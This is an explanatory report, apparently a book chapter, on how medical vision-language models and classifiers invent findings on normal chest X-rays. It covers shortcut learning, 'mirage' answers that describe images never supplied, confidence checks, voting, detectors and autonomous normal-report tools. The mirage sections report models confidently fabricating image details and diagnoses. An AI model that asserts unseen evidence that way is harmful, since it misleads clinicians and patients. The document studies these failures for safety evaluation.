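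A keyword program compared the findings in each answer with the labels, accounting for negations such as "no evidence of". A normal image has no labelled finding to miss, so every error the program counted there was a false pattern claim. A Gemini model then judged how serious the errors were, rating an error "severe" if it could lead to wrong treatment or a missed finding. GPT-5.1 served as a second judge, so its own severe rate comes from the keyword program alone.

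The first two columns below cover all three requests on the normal images. The last column is derived from the models' overall scores on the yes/no questions and covers about 180 questions about absent findings, 153 of them on normal images.

| Model | Answers with an invented finding | Answers with a severe error | "Yes" when the finding was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 7.6% | 32.8% | about 23% |
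| Qwen2-VL | 43.4% | 55.2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 42.9% | about 19% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.3% | 75.8% | about 100% |
| InternVL2 | 70.8% | 73.2% | not known |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 66.7% | about 93% |

BiomedCLIP's rate is low partly because it tends to report nothing. On images with exactly one abnormality, 81% of its answers contained an error, and most of its errors overall were omissions.

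Error rates depended heavily on the form of the request. Across all 856 images, the five free-text models made errors in 97% to 99% of their differential diagnoses but in only 21% to 65% of their yes/no answers. Wang and Li therefore recommend yes/no questions as an easy first defence. However, "yes" was the right answer to 79% of these questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would be wrong only 21% of the time. LLaVA-NeXT almost always did. Gemini's error rate fell from 96% when describing an image to 21% on yes/no questions, but it answered "yes" for nearly every absent finding.

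GPT-5.1 did benefit from yes/no questions. It answered "yes" for about a fifth of absent findings, but its overall rate on normal images implies that it invented something in roughly 70% of its answers to the other two requests. A yes/no question seems to reduce false claims only if the model readily answers "no".

### How far to trust these figures

Asking for a differential diagnosis implies that something is wrong, just as asking for the rule behind a random series implies that there is one. A model that lists pneumonia as a possibility has done what the user asked, but the keyword program may count this as an invented finding. Wang and Li acknowledge that the request encourages models to speculate about normal images. They used only one wording for each request.

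Some of the "normal" images may also have been abnormal. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, had three chest specialists re-examine X-rays from four Danish hospitals. The original reports had missed the abnormality in 299 of 1,078 abnormal cases, though many of the missed abnormalities were minor. A model that correctly reported an abnormality like these could appear to have invented it, but such errors are unlikely to explain a rate as high as Gemini's 89%.

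The severity grades are less reliable than the keyword counts. Wang and Li checked the Gemini judge against human markers on 210 answers. The humans found no errors in 38 of them, but the judge reported errors in 34 of those 38. These false reports may be why four models in the table have more severe errors than invented findings. Wang and Li attribute the poor agreement to the small number of clean answers. A small number can explain a low agreement statistic, but not why the judge got nearly all of the clean answers wrong.

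They also conclude that models make the most severe errors on normal images, because 51.9% of the errors there were severe, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% on abnormal images. But averaged over the six models, a smaller share of whole answers contained a severe error for normal images (58%) than for images with a single abnormality (65%). The best-supported finding is that most of these models often report disease on images whose radiologists reported none.

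### Confidence, length and voting as safeguards

The models' stated confidence was a poor predictor of errors. Qwen2-VL reported 100% confidence in 89% of its answers, and 74% of those answers contained an error. Gemini was the best calibrated of the five models with usable data, but it invented findings on normal images more often than any other model. Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, tested six models on brain scans and found that the most accurate model was also the most confident when wrong.

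The length of an answer was a better indicator of errors. Answers with errors averaged 1,297 characters and clean ones 402. A cut-off of 745 characters would catch 69% of the faulty answers and wrongly flag 11% of the clean ones. Much of this difference comes from the type of request, because yes/no answers are short and differential diagnoses are long. When a faulty answer and a clean one were picked at random from the same type of request, the faulty one was longer 79% of the time for differential diagnoses, 65% for descriptions and 45% for yes/no answers.

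A long answer also has more room for mistakes, but it isn't necessarily worse overall. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared five medical models with radiologists on 478 emergency patients. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, wrote a median of 275 words per image, and the radiologists wrote 5. Yet expert readers had clinically significant disagreements with 28% of MedGemma's reports and 30% of the radiologists'. Length may be a useful reason to have a person check an answer, but it doesn't help much in identifying which finding is false.

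Wang and Li also combined all six models by taking a vote on each finding. The table gives their results, along with d', the measure of discrimination, calculated from the two error rates.

| Report a finding if | Absent findings reported | Real findings missed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| any model mentions it | 32.9% | 12.4% | 1.6 |
| at least two do | 14.9% | 30.0% | 1.6 |
| at least three do | 5.4% | 53.0% | 1.5 |
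| at least four do | 0.8% | 72.7% | 1.8 |
| a vote weighted by calibration passes | 9.9% | 35.8% | 1.7 |
| a vote weighted by each model's record on that finding passes | 5.0% | 51.9% | 1.6 |

The last rule produced the study's headline result, an 84.8% cut in fabrication compared with reporting whatever any of the six models mentions, which few hospitals would do. It also raised the share of real findings missed from about one in eight to over half. The combined system's ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones hardly changed, so the voting mostly raised the threshold for reporting a finding. That can still be useful if radiologists check everything.

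### Models that never find a collapsed lung

A model that always says a disease is absent will never falsely report it. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five open models yes/no questions about seven findings, using 432 images with each finding and 432 without it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B answered "no" to all 864 questions about pneumothorax. On the same images, MedGemma detected 38% of the pneumothorax cases and Lingshu, another medical model, detected 67%.

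The two failing models gave fluent reasons for their answers. For example, Qwen described the gap that a pneumothorax leaves between the lung and the chest wall, then wrote that the image did not show one. A doctor reading this could not tell it from a correct report that there was no pneumothorax.

Kale and Bajwa ruled out several simple explanations. The models still failed with sharper images and, apart from a few detections by HuatuoGPT, with other prompts. They again found none of 432 cases, including the 144 largest, in a second dataset where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. A version of Qwen with ten times as many parameters found only 4% of the cases in the first dataset.

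The researchers then measured how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" before it answered. Given a random image with a pneumothorax and a random image without one, Qwen leaned further towards "yes" for the pneumothorax image 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. HuatuoGPT did so 64% of the time and Lingshu 84%. On the same images, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity did slightly worse, with about 55% for Qwen, 61% for HuatuoGPT and 79% for Lingshu. On the second dataset, where the labels are more reliable, the classifier reached 72%, 75% and 85%.

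Kale and Bajwa conclude that the failing models represent the finding internally but suppress it in their answers. The evidence supports this in part, but it also shows that these models are poor at telling scans with the finding from scans without it. If Qwen said "yes" more readily, it would find some cases but also make many false claims. This happened with HuatuoGPT and nodules, which are small spots on the lung. When Kale and Bajwa required a one-word answer, its hit rate rose from under 1% to 79%, but its rate of false claims rose by about as much.

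A model's threshold for reporting can also vary from one finding to another. MedGemma found 95% of atelectasis cases (a partial collapse of the lung) but also reported the condition on 68% of the images without it. For pneumothorax, the corresponding rates were 38% and 5%. MedGemma distinguished images with and without each condition about equally well (d' was about 1.1 for atelectasis and 1.3 for pneumothorax), but its threshold for reporting pneumothorax was much higher, so no single adjustment could correct both the false reports of atelectasis and the missed cases of pneumothorax.

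The rate of false claims can also depend on which hospital the scans come from. In *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026), MedGemma reported nothing as present in any of 21,862 judgments on the PadChest dataset. A result this uniform may have a technical cause, such as the way the images were stored. CheXagent, the other model in the audit, had a false-claim rate for atelectasis 56 percentage points higher on one dataset than on another. A hospital therefore cannot assume that rates measured elsewhere will hold for its own scans.

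### Written reports and newer models

Lim and colleagues checked the X-ray reports against CT scans from the same day. They defined a hallucination narrowly, as information that could not come from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier image. By this definition, the commercial model AIRead hallucinated in 0.3% of its reports, but it reported lung opacity, a cloudy area that often indicates infection, in 65 of the 221 patients whose CT showed none. A low hallucination rate therefore does not guarantee a low rate of false claims. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with AIRead's maker.

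In that study, Lingshu's free reports missed all nine cases of pneumothorax, although the model found most of them when Kale and Bajwa asked directly. Nine cases are too few for a firm comparison, but a model that leaves a disease out of a free report may never have checked for it.

Newer general models still invent findings. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) tested three of them on clinical photographs. On 40 photographs that mostly showed normal findings or harmless variations, GPT-6 Astra had a false-claim rate of 37.5%, Gemini 4 Argon 35% and Claude Fable 5.1 25%. On another 40 that more often showed serious abnormalities, Claude missed findings in 27.5%, GPT-6 Astra in 10% and Gemini in 7.5%. Claude's lower false-claim rate may therefore reflect caution rather than skill. With so few photographs, the difference between Claude's 10 false claims and GPT-6 Astra's 15 could also be chance. Because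 the test used photographs of patients rather than X-rays, its rates cannot show how much models have improved since HalluCXR.

### Clearing normal X-rays without a radiologist

Some companies sell systems built to recognise normal chest X-rays. Such a system clears an image by reporting that it shows no abnormality, and sends every other image to a radiologist.

Plesner and colleagues ran a commercial tool on past X-rays from 1,529 patients. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal images, or 28%, and wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. One of these ten was critical. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a second Danish study, which tried several thresholds on 1,961 patients. The radiology news site AuntMinnie gives the results for each threshold in *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest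 x-rays?* *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* (2024) evaluated a tool on 14,057 outpatient cases. The last two rows of the table come from evaluations that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed.

| Setting | Abnormal images | Normal images cleared | Abnormal images missed | Cleared images that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals, first study | 72% | 28% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
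| Danish hospitals, second study, strictest threshold | 63% | 24.5% | 0.1% | about 0.7% |
| Same study, loosest threshold | 63% | 52.7% | 2% | about 6% |
| Outpatients | 29% | 29% | 1.1% | about 1.5% |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 72.5% | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| General population, India | 0.3% | almost 100% | 33% | 0.1% |

The last column gives the chance that a null report is wrong, which depends heavily on how many patients are ill. The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal images, but only one in 1,000 of its null reports was wrong. A program that called every image normal would have been wrong on three in 1,000. The outpatient tool missed a far smaller share of abnormal images, but its null reports were wrong more often because a larger share of its patients had abnormalities.

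Results also depend on how a study defines "normal". The first Danish study counted even trivial findings as abnormal, whereas the second grouped them with the normal images. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* evaluated a tool that recognised 346 of 458 normal images and caught 62 of 64 abnormal ones. Some of the false alarms came from nipple shadows, and others may have been real but harmless findings, such as old rib fractures.

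Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical use, but the evidence seems too weak for such a general claim. They rated five of the 11 evaluations they reviewed as having a high risk of bias, and only two of the 11 were prospective, meaning that researchers tested the system on new patients as they arrived. One of those two was Vasilev's own study of 575,549 images in Russia, which lists 290 missed abnormalities and no false alarms. But its figures imply that 45% of a general population had abnormal X-rays, well above the 1% to 20% that the review cites. The study may have counted every image that the system sent to a radiologist as abnormal, which would make false alarms impossible by definition.

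### What makes these null reports safer

The tool in the first Danish study flagged 72% of the normal images, a higher rate than five of the six models in HalluCXR. Its discrimination was good but not exceptional, with a d' of about 1.8. Its safety comes mainly from how it uses its scores.

In the second Danish study, the tool gave each image a score for each of 85 findings. The manufacturer put the scores on a common scale and used the highest as the score for the whole image. An image was cleared only if this score fell below a threshold, which the researchers set so low that few abnormal images would be cleared. A null report from this tool therefore means that all 85 findings scored below the threshold. It does not cover findings that are not on the list.

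All other images go to a radiologist. This referral is an abstention, so a mistaken flag takes some of a radiologist's time but does not put an invented disease in the patient's record. The flag could still influence the radiologist and lead to unnecessary tests, a concern that Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) raise about tools set to miss very little in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*.

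The tool needs to be set to miss fewer abnormal images than radiologists do. When the second Danish study matched the tool's miss rate to that of the hospitals' own reports, the tool's misses were more serious. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* reports critical miss rates of 2.2% for the tool and 1.1% for the radiologists. The lead researcher, Louis Plesner, thinks this is because radiologists consider the patient's circumstances and the tool does not.

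A general model might work in a similar way. A hospital could ask it about each finding on a list, use how strongly it favours "yes" as a score, and set a separate threshold for each finding. Kale and Bajwa's results suggest that this might work for Lingshu, but hardly for Qwen.

### Where the law allows it

In 2022, Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, received European certification for ChestLink, the first system approved to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Sectra, a medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit* page. According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, Oxipit first runs a clinic's own X-rays through ChestLink to see how many it can clear with high certainty, then evaluates the system in use before letting it report alone. This precaution makes sense because error rates can vary a lot between hospitals.

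Nash and colleagues explain that autonomous reporting is illegal in the United Kingdom because the law requires a human to sign off every report. The recent American decisions concern tools that assist radiologists. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a system that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in September for marking suspected abnormalities. Palmer (2026) reported in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that the agency gave breakthrough status in June to two tools that draft whole reports for radiologists to review. That status can speed up the agency's review but is not an approval.

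If radiologists stop seeing the images that the system clears, they can no longer notice the abnormalities it misses. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists read a random sample of those images. They also point out that a correct report of a normal X-ray may not show what is wrong with the patient. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan after a normal chest X-ray.

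## How can a model report a finding without using the evidence?

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" also show a tube. A model that trains on these X-rays can learn to look for the tube instead of the trapped air. It will report a pneumothorax in a patient who has recovered but still has the tube, and miss one in an untreated patient. The tube is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't the evidence the model is supposed to use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many apparently separate failures of deep learning are symptoms of this problem.

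### How a model learns a shortcut

Suppose a hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays for training. A hundred show a pneumothorax, and 80 of those also show a tube. Of the other 900, only 18 show a tube. Training adjusts the model so that its answers match the labels more often. A tube is a sharp, bright line and the edge of a collapsed lung is faint, so the tube is probably easier to learn. A model that reports a pneumothorax whenever it detects a tube will be correct on 80 of the X-rays with a pneumothorax and 882 of the others, an accuracy of 96%. The labels don't indicate which part of the image matters, so only the 38 errors push the model towards using the lung itself.

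The developers then test the model on new X-rays. If these come from the same hospital, the model again scores about 96%, because tubes accompany the disease there too. The problem appears only when patients have the disease without a tube, or a tube without the disease. In an emergency department where no patient has a tube yet, the hit rate falls from 80% to zero. On a ward where every patient has recovered but still has a tube, the false-claim rate rises from 2% to 100%.

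Language models also learn shortcuts from text. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained three OLMo 2 models on facts from several subject areas, giving each area its own sentence pattern. The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts when the prompt used the familiar pattern, but only 40% to 51% when it used a pattern from another area. Replacing key words with their opposites made little difference (90% to 93%). The models had clearly learned to use the form of a question as a cue to its answer, but they did not rely on form alone, since they completed only 13% to 24% when the familiar pattern contained random words.

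### Hospital markers and COVID-19

The chest-tube example appears in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which measured how much a shortcut can inflate a test score. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. The researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Given one new X-ray with pneumonia and one without from this combined pool, the network ranked the one with pneumonia higher 93% of the time. For X-rays from Indiana, it did so 82% of the time.

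Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, would have reached 86% on the combined pool. That rule can't distinguish between patients at the same hospital, and within single hospitals the network reached only 81% at Mount Sinai and 73% at the NIH. Another network identified the hospital from the image alone for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two systems. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. But the marker wasn't necessary, because most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the hospital.

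The shortcut also made false reports of pneumonia look rarer. Zech and colleagues set the threshold for each test so that the network caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases. It then falsely reported pneumonia on 29% of pneumonia-free X-rays in the combined Mount Sinai and NIH pool, but on 55% at Mount Sinai, 77% at the NIH and 77% in Indiana. The combined rate is lower than either hospital's because telling the hospitals apart is much easier than finding pneumonia.

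To test the cause, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia in the training set | Correct rankings, same two hospitals | Correct rankings, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at each hospital | 74% | 73% |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 90% | 64% |

Strengthening the link between hospital and disease raised the network's scores on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and probably made it less accurate at other hospitals. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

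An even stronger link arose early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers often took COVID-19 images from one source and other images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this situation with 408 COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. Their networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, also did much worse on the original set.

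DeGrave and colleagues then edited individual X-rays. In one example, they replaced the left/right marker on an image without COVID-19 with one from a COVID-19 image. This multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, a larger effect than almost all of 1,000 random patches of the same size. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top multiplied the odds by about 700. These are single examples, so they show how strong a cue can be but not its average effect.

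The images also contained real signs of disease that a network could learn. The researchers trained a second kind of network to make ordinary X-rays resemble COVID-19 ones, and it clouded the lungs as well as changing the markers. They conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs. They also warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both the old and new hospitals, such as the patient's sex.

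Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested several COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found both differences in one dataset assembled by computer scientists and neither in three curated by medical professionals. Such a test can't rule out shortcuts based on other cues.

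### Why a classifier finds something in noise

A classifier with a fixed list of classes has a further problem, because it has to choose from the list even if the image contains nothing relevant. It first gives each class a score s, and then usually converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n)]

Suppose an image of random noise gets scores of 4 for pneumonia, 1 for fluid around the lung and 0 for a normal chest. The formula gives pneumonia a probability of 94%. If the scores were −6, −9 and −10 instead, pneumonia would still get 94%, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The probability measures how well a class fits compared with the others, but not whether any of them fits. Including a "normal" class doesn't fix this, since noise is not a normal chest either.

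In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune generated images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but that a leading classifier labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. Later researchers gave classifiers ways to reject unfamiliar inputs. One method rejects an image if the classifier's highest class probability is low, but this fails when the classifier is confident about noise. Another adds unrelated images to the training data and teaches the classifier to give every class equal probability when it sees such images.

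Models that write free text can say that an image is unsuitable, but they don't always do so. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked several systems yes/no questions about findings after replacing every X-ray with the same noise image or the same photograph of a cat. An image-only classifier that had to answer every question answered "yes" to 77% of them with the noise and 84% with the cat. Google's Gemma 4 26B declined 840 of the 1,852 questions with the noise and 1,599 with the cat, usually explaining that the image showed no chest. Whenever it answered, it said "no", as did Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma 1.5 4B. These "no" answers didn't invent a finding, but the models should have abstained because there was no chest to examine.

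### Findings from images that nobody supplied

A model can also describe an image in detail when there is no image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent the questions without any images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without mentioning the missing image or expressing any doubt. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage, a term they also use for answers that treat an unrelated image as the one in question.

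The details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate, counted 98 people in a crowd and reported a large stroke in the left side of a brain. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. GPT-5 also wrote a complete report of a normal chest X-ray, so a mirage can be a report that no pattern is present as well as a false claim that one is.

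Mirages became more common when the prompt implied that an image was present. A standard instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The models' public chat interfaces produced fewer mirages, but stating the number of attachments as 1 raised the rate again. The exact rates depend on GPT-5's judgments, which were based only on whether an answer mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty, so a confident refusal for some other reason could have counted as a mirage.

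To see what models invent in medical cases, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, tissue slide and photograph of a mole, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but it was outnumbered by diseases, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours. The prompt said that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which encouraged the model to name a disease. So the results show what Gemini invents in response to a leading question, and the other models may behave differently. Inventing diseases is still dangerous, because a patient whose upload fails may ask this kind of question.

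### High scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues then ran standard image tests with the images removed. They report that four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy across six tests. The following figures cover three of the tests and are partly derived from the study's counts of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-5.1, with → without images | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
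|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% → 43.8% | 63.5% → 44.9% | 68.8% → 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% → 43.9% | 65.9% → 49.2% | 77.8% → 37.9% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 76.0% → 47.9% | 68.0% → 49.6% | 81.0% → 44.6% |

On these counts Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47% to 55% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score about 20% to 25%, so a model can keep some accuracy without any skill, but every model did better than guessing. Some questions include a written case history that legitimately helps, and the models may have seen other questions during training.

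Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On the private test questions, it beat every leading model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that many of the questions can be answered from the wording of the questions and answer options alone. It doesn't establish that the leading models got their scores this way, because the small model had learned the test's patterns in training, and neither the leading models nor the radiologists had that practice.

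Finally, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests in the table. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2, a split that chance alone would rarely produce. GPT-5.1 had the same question and no image in both conditions, so if it had been choosing the most likely answer each time, the scores should have been about equal.

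Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two ways. When it treats the image as missing, it reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question. When it proceeds as if there were an image, it describes one that fits an answer, using hidden patterns that it does not use when guessing openly. In a related test, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the test, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to that test.

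A simpler explanation is that the word "guess" led GPT-5.1 to try less hard. The new instruction also asked it to write down its reason, which may have changed its answers. The study used one model and one wording for this comparison and did not examine the model's internal workings. Telling the model that the image is missing but asking it to reason as carefully as it can would help separate the explanations. In either case, test designers who ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need the image will probably miss some.

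The study's own method deletes every question that any of the models answers correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in each test. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, the three models scored only 15% to 23% with the images, roughly what guessing would give. But the method also removes questions the models guessed correctly and keeps those they tend to get wrong, so these scores probably understate how well the models use the images.

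Asadi and colleagues suspect that mirages come from training in which a model can often predict the right answer from the text alone. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also traces them to the training objective.

### Do models use the image when they have one?

Removing an image shows how a model answers without it, but not whether the model uses an image when it has one. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this by asking the same question about a different patient's X-ray. In one version the correct answer stayed the same, and in the other it was reversed. A model that read X-rays perfectly would always keep its answer in the first version and always change it in the second.

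| System | Correct answers that changed, same correct answer | Correct answers that changed, opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 18% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 22% | 54% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 24% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed with the image, but not according to whether the disease was present. The other four systems used the image, yet about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the correct answer was reversed. Some of the labels are probably wrong, so even a very good reader would score below 100%. But in a separate test on 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%.

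These differences were not visible in ordinary accuracy. A text-only version of MedGemma, which never received an X-ray, scored 55.3% on all 2,548 questions, ahead of both Mistral and LLaVA-Med. It answered "yes" to almost everything, so it scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, higher than Gemma 4. On questions that required the image, the average of its accuracy on "yes" cases and its accuracy on "no" cases was 53%. Gemma 4, the best of the models that read both images and text, reached only 63%.

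### Signs of a mirage inside the model

If a mirage has a recognisable internal pattern, software might detect it while the model is working. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for such a pattern in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as properly based on the image if the model said it could not answer without it. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

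To keep the probes from relying on the topic, the researchers paired answers about the same image to slightly reworded questions. On radiology questions, the probes were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that read only the text of the answers reached 62% and 59%. The internal activity therefore seems to carry some information beyond the text, although the advantage is modest. The labels are also uncertain, because a model may give the same answer twice when the image confirmed what the question had already made likely.

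Another probe reached 97% and 96% by comparing the model's activity with and without the image, but it may mainly be detecting the model's statement that the image was missing. The researchers had defined the labels by comparing the model's answers under the same two conditions. In cases where the model properly based its finding on the image, its answer without the image said that the image was missing.

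Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text and ignores the image. In the other, the text isn't enough, and the model forms a false internal image. They point out that the radiology questions contain few textual clues but gave the clearest signal. If they are right, removing clues from the questions would not stop the second kind. But they found no signal in the parts of the models that process images, so "false image" may be a misleading description. They present the idea as a hypothesis and have not tested it by changing the models' internal activity.

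### Screening out blank and unrelated images

A separate program can check whether an image suits the question before the user sees an answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built around CLIP, a model that measures how closely images and text match. CLIP processes an image in a series of layers, and the detector compares small patches of the image with the question at each layer, since a suitable image should match the question increasingly well in the later layers.

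Miah and colleagues tested it on 19,004 pairs of images and questions. A quarter of the images were correct, a quarter were wrong but of the same general type, a quarter were of a different type and a quarter were black. With an ordinary prompt, 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered 76% to 100% of the questions whose image was unsuitable. The detector alone cut this to 10%, and a version that added other checks cut it to between 8% and 10%. (The study reports lower rates because it divides by all inputs, including the suitable ones.)

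The detector also rejects some suitable images. In the best combined result, it classified 88.4% of inputs correctly and accepted unsuitable images in another 6.4%. If the remaining 5.2% were all suitable images that it rejected, it would have rejected about a fifth of all suitable images.

This kind of screening can catch a failed upload or the wrong patient's scan, but it cannot prevent the errors on normal X-rays in HalluCXR. A normal chest X-ray is suitable for a question about pneumonia, so the detector should accept it, and the model may still invent the disease.

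### Why confidence checks can miss shortcuts

Many methods for catching errors assume that a model is less confident when it is making something up. This assumption can fail when the model relies on a shortcut, because a strong cue makes it confident whether or not it has examined the evidence.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, demonstrated this with 20,000 fictional people, each with six facts such as a birth city and an employer. They controlled how often a person's surname determined these facts. They trained small language models on half of the people, then asked the models about people who were not in the training data. When surnames carried no information, some methods detected invented answers well. When surnames determined the facts 90% of the time, most methods failed, including probes of the models' internal activity. Training the models to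 say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as the link between surnames and facts grew stronger, even in models ten times as large.

Wang and colleagues explain why with a mathematical argument. Suppose the right answer to a yes/no question is +1 or −1. Among cases with a certain cue, 99% are +1, so the best average prediction is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Among cases without the cue, half are +1, so the best prediction is 0. A confidence check withholds any answer whose prediction is too close to 0. They prove that, with enough data, a broad class of simple models predict close to 0.98 for new cases with the cue, even if they have memorised every training example. Any fixed threshold below 0.98 therefore lets these answers through. The proof extends to some very wide neural networks, but not to language models as developers train them in practice.

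As long as the cue still predicts the answer, this confidence is justified, because 99% of the answers will be right. The check fails for the rare exceptions, and it fails badly when the cue stops predicting the answer. In the chest-tube example, 80 of the 98 training X-rays with a tube showed a pneumothorax, so a calibrated model would report the disease with 82% confidence. On the ward of recovered patients, it would be just as confident but always wrong, and it would give the same answer if asked ten times.

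Wang and colleagues found a similar tendency in larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. When the names in a question and in the model's answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the models were more confident and repeated their answers more consistently. This is weaker evidence than the surname experiment, because names that often appear together usually have a real connection.

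Confidence scores also failed to show whether chest X-ray models had used the evidence. When Lotfinia and colleagues covered the area where radiologists had marked the disease, some correct answers changed, which showed that they depended on that area, and others did not. The models had been no more confident in the answers that changed than in those that stayed the same. The same method would work for the chest tube. A tester could cover the tube, ask again and see whether the pneumothorax disappears from the report.

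## What do forensic systems report when there is no match?

Police often search for people who are not in their records. If a detective compares a photograph of an unknown thief with a database of past arrests, and the thief has never been arrested, the correct result is a null report. Whether face-search software can give one depends largely on a single setting.

### Searching for someone who isn't in the database

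Face recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person (the probe) with every face in a database of known people (the gallery). A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the software scores how similar the probe's numbers are to those of each gallery face. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US standards agency NIST, Grother (2026) distinguishes two ways to use these scores. For an investigation, the software returns the highest-scoring faces, however low their scores, and a person reviews them. For automatic identification, it returns only faces that score above a threshold.

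A face search without a similarity threshold always returns someone, because one face in the gallery must be the most similar. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows how much the threshold matters for the software behind Britain's Police National Database. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 images. The gallery contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

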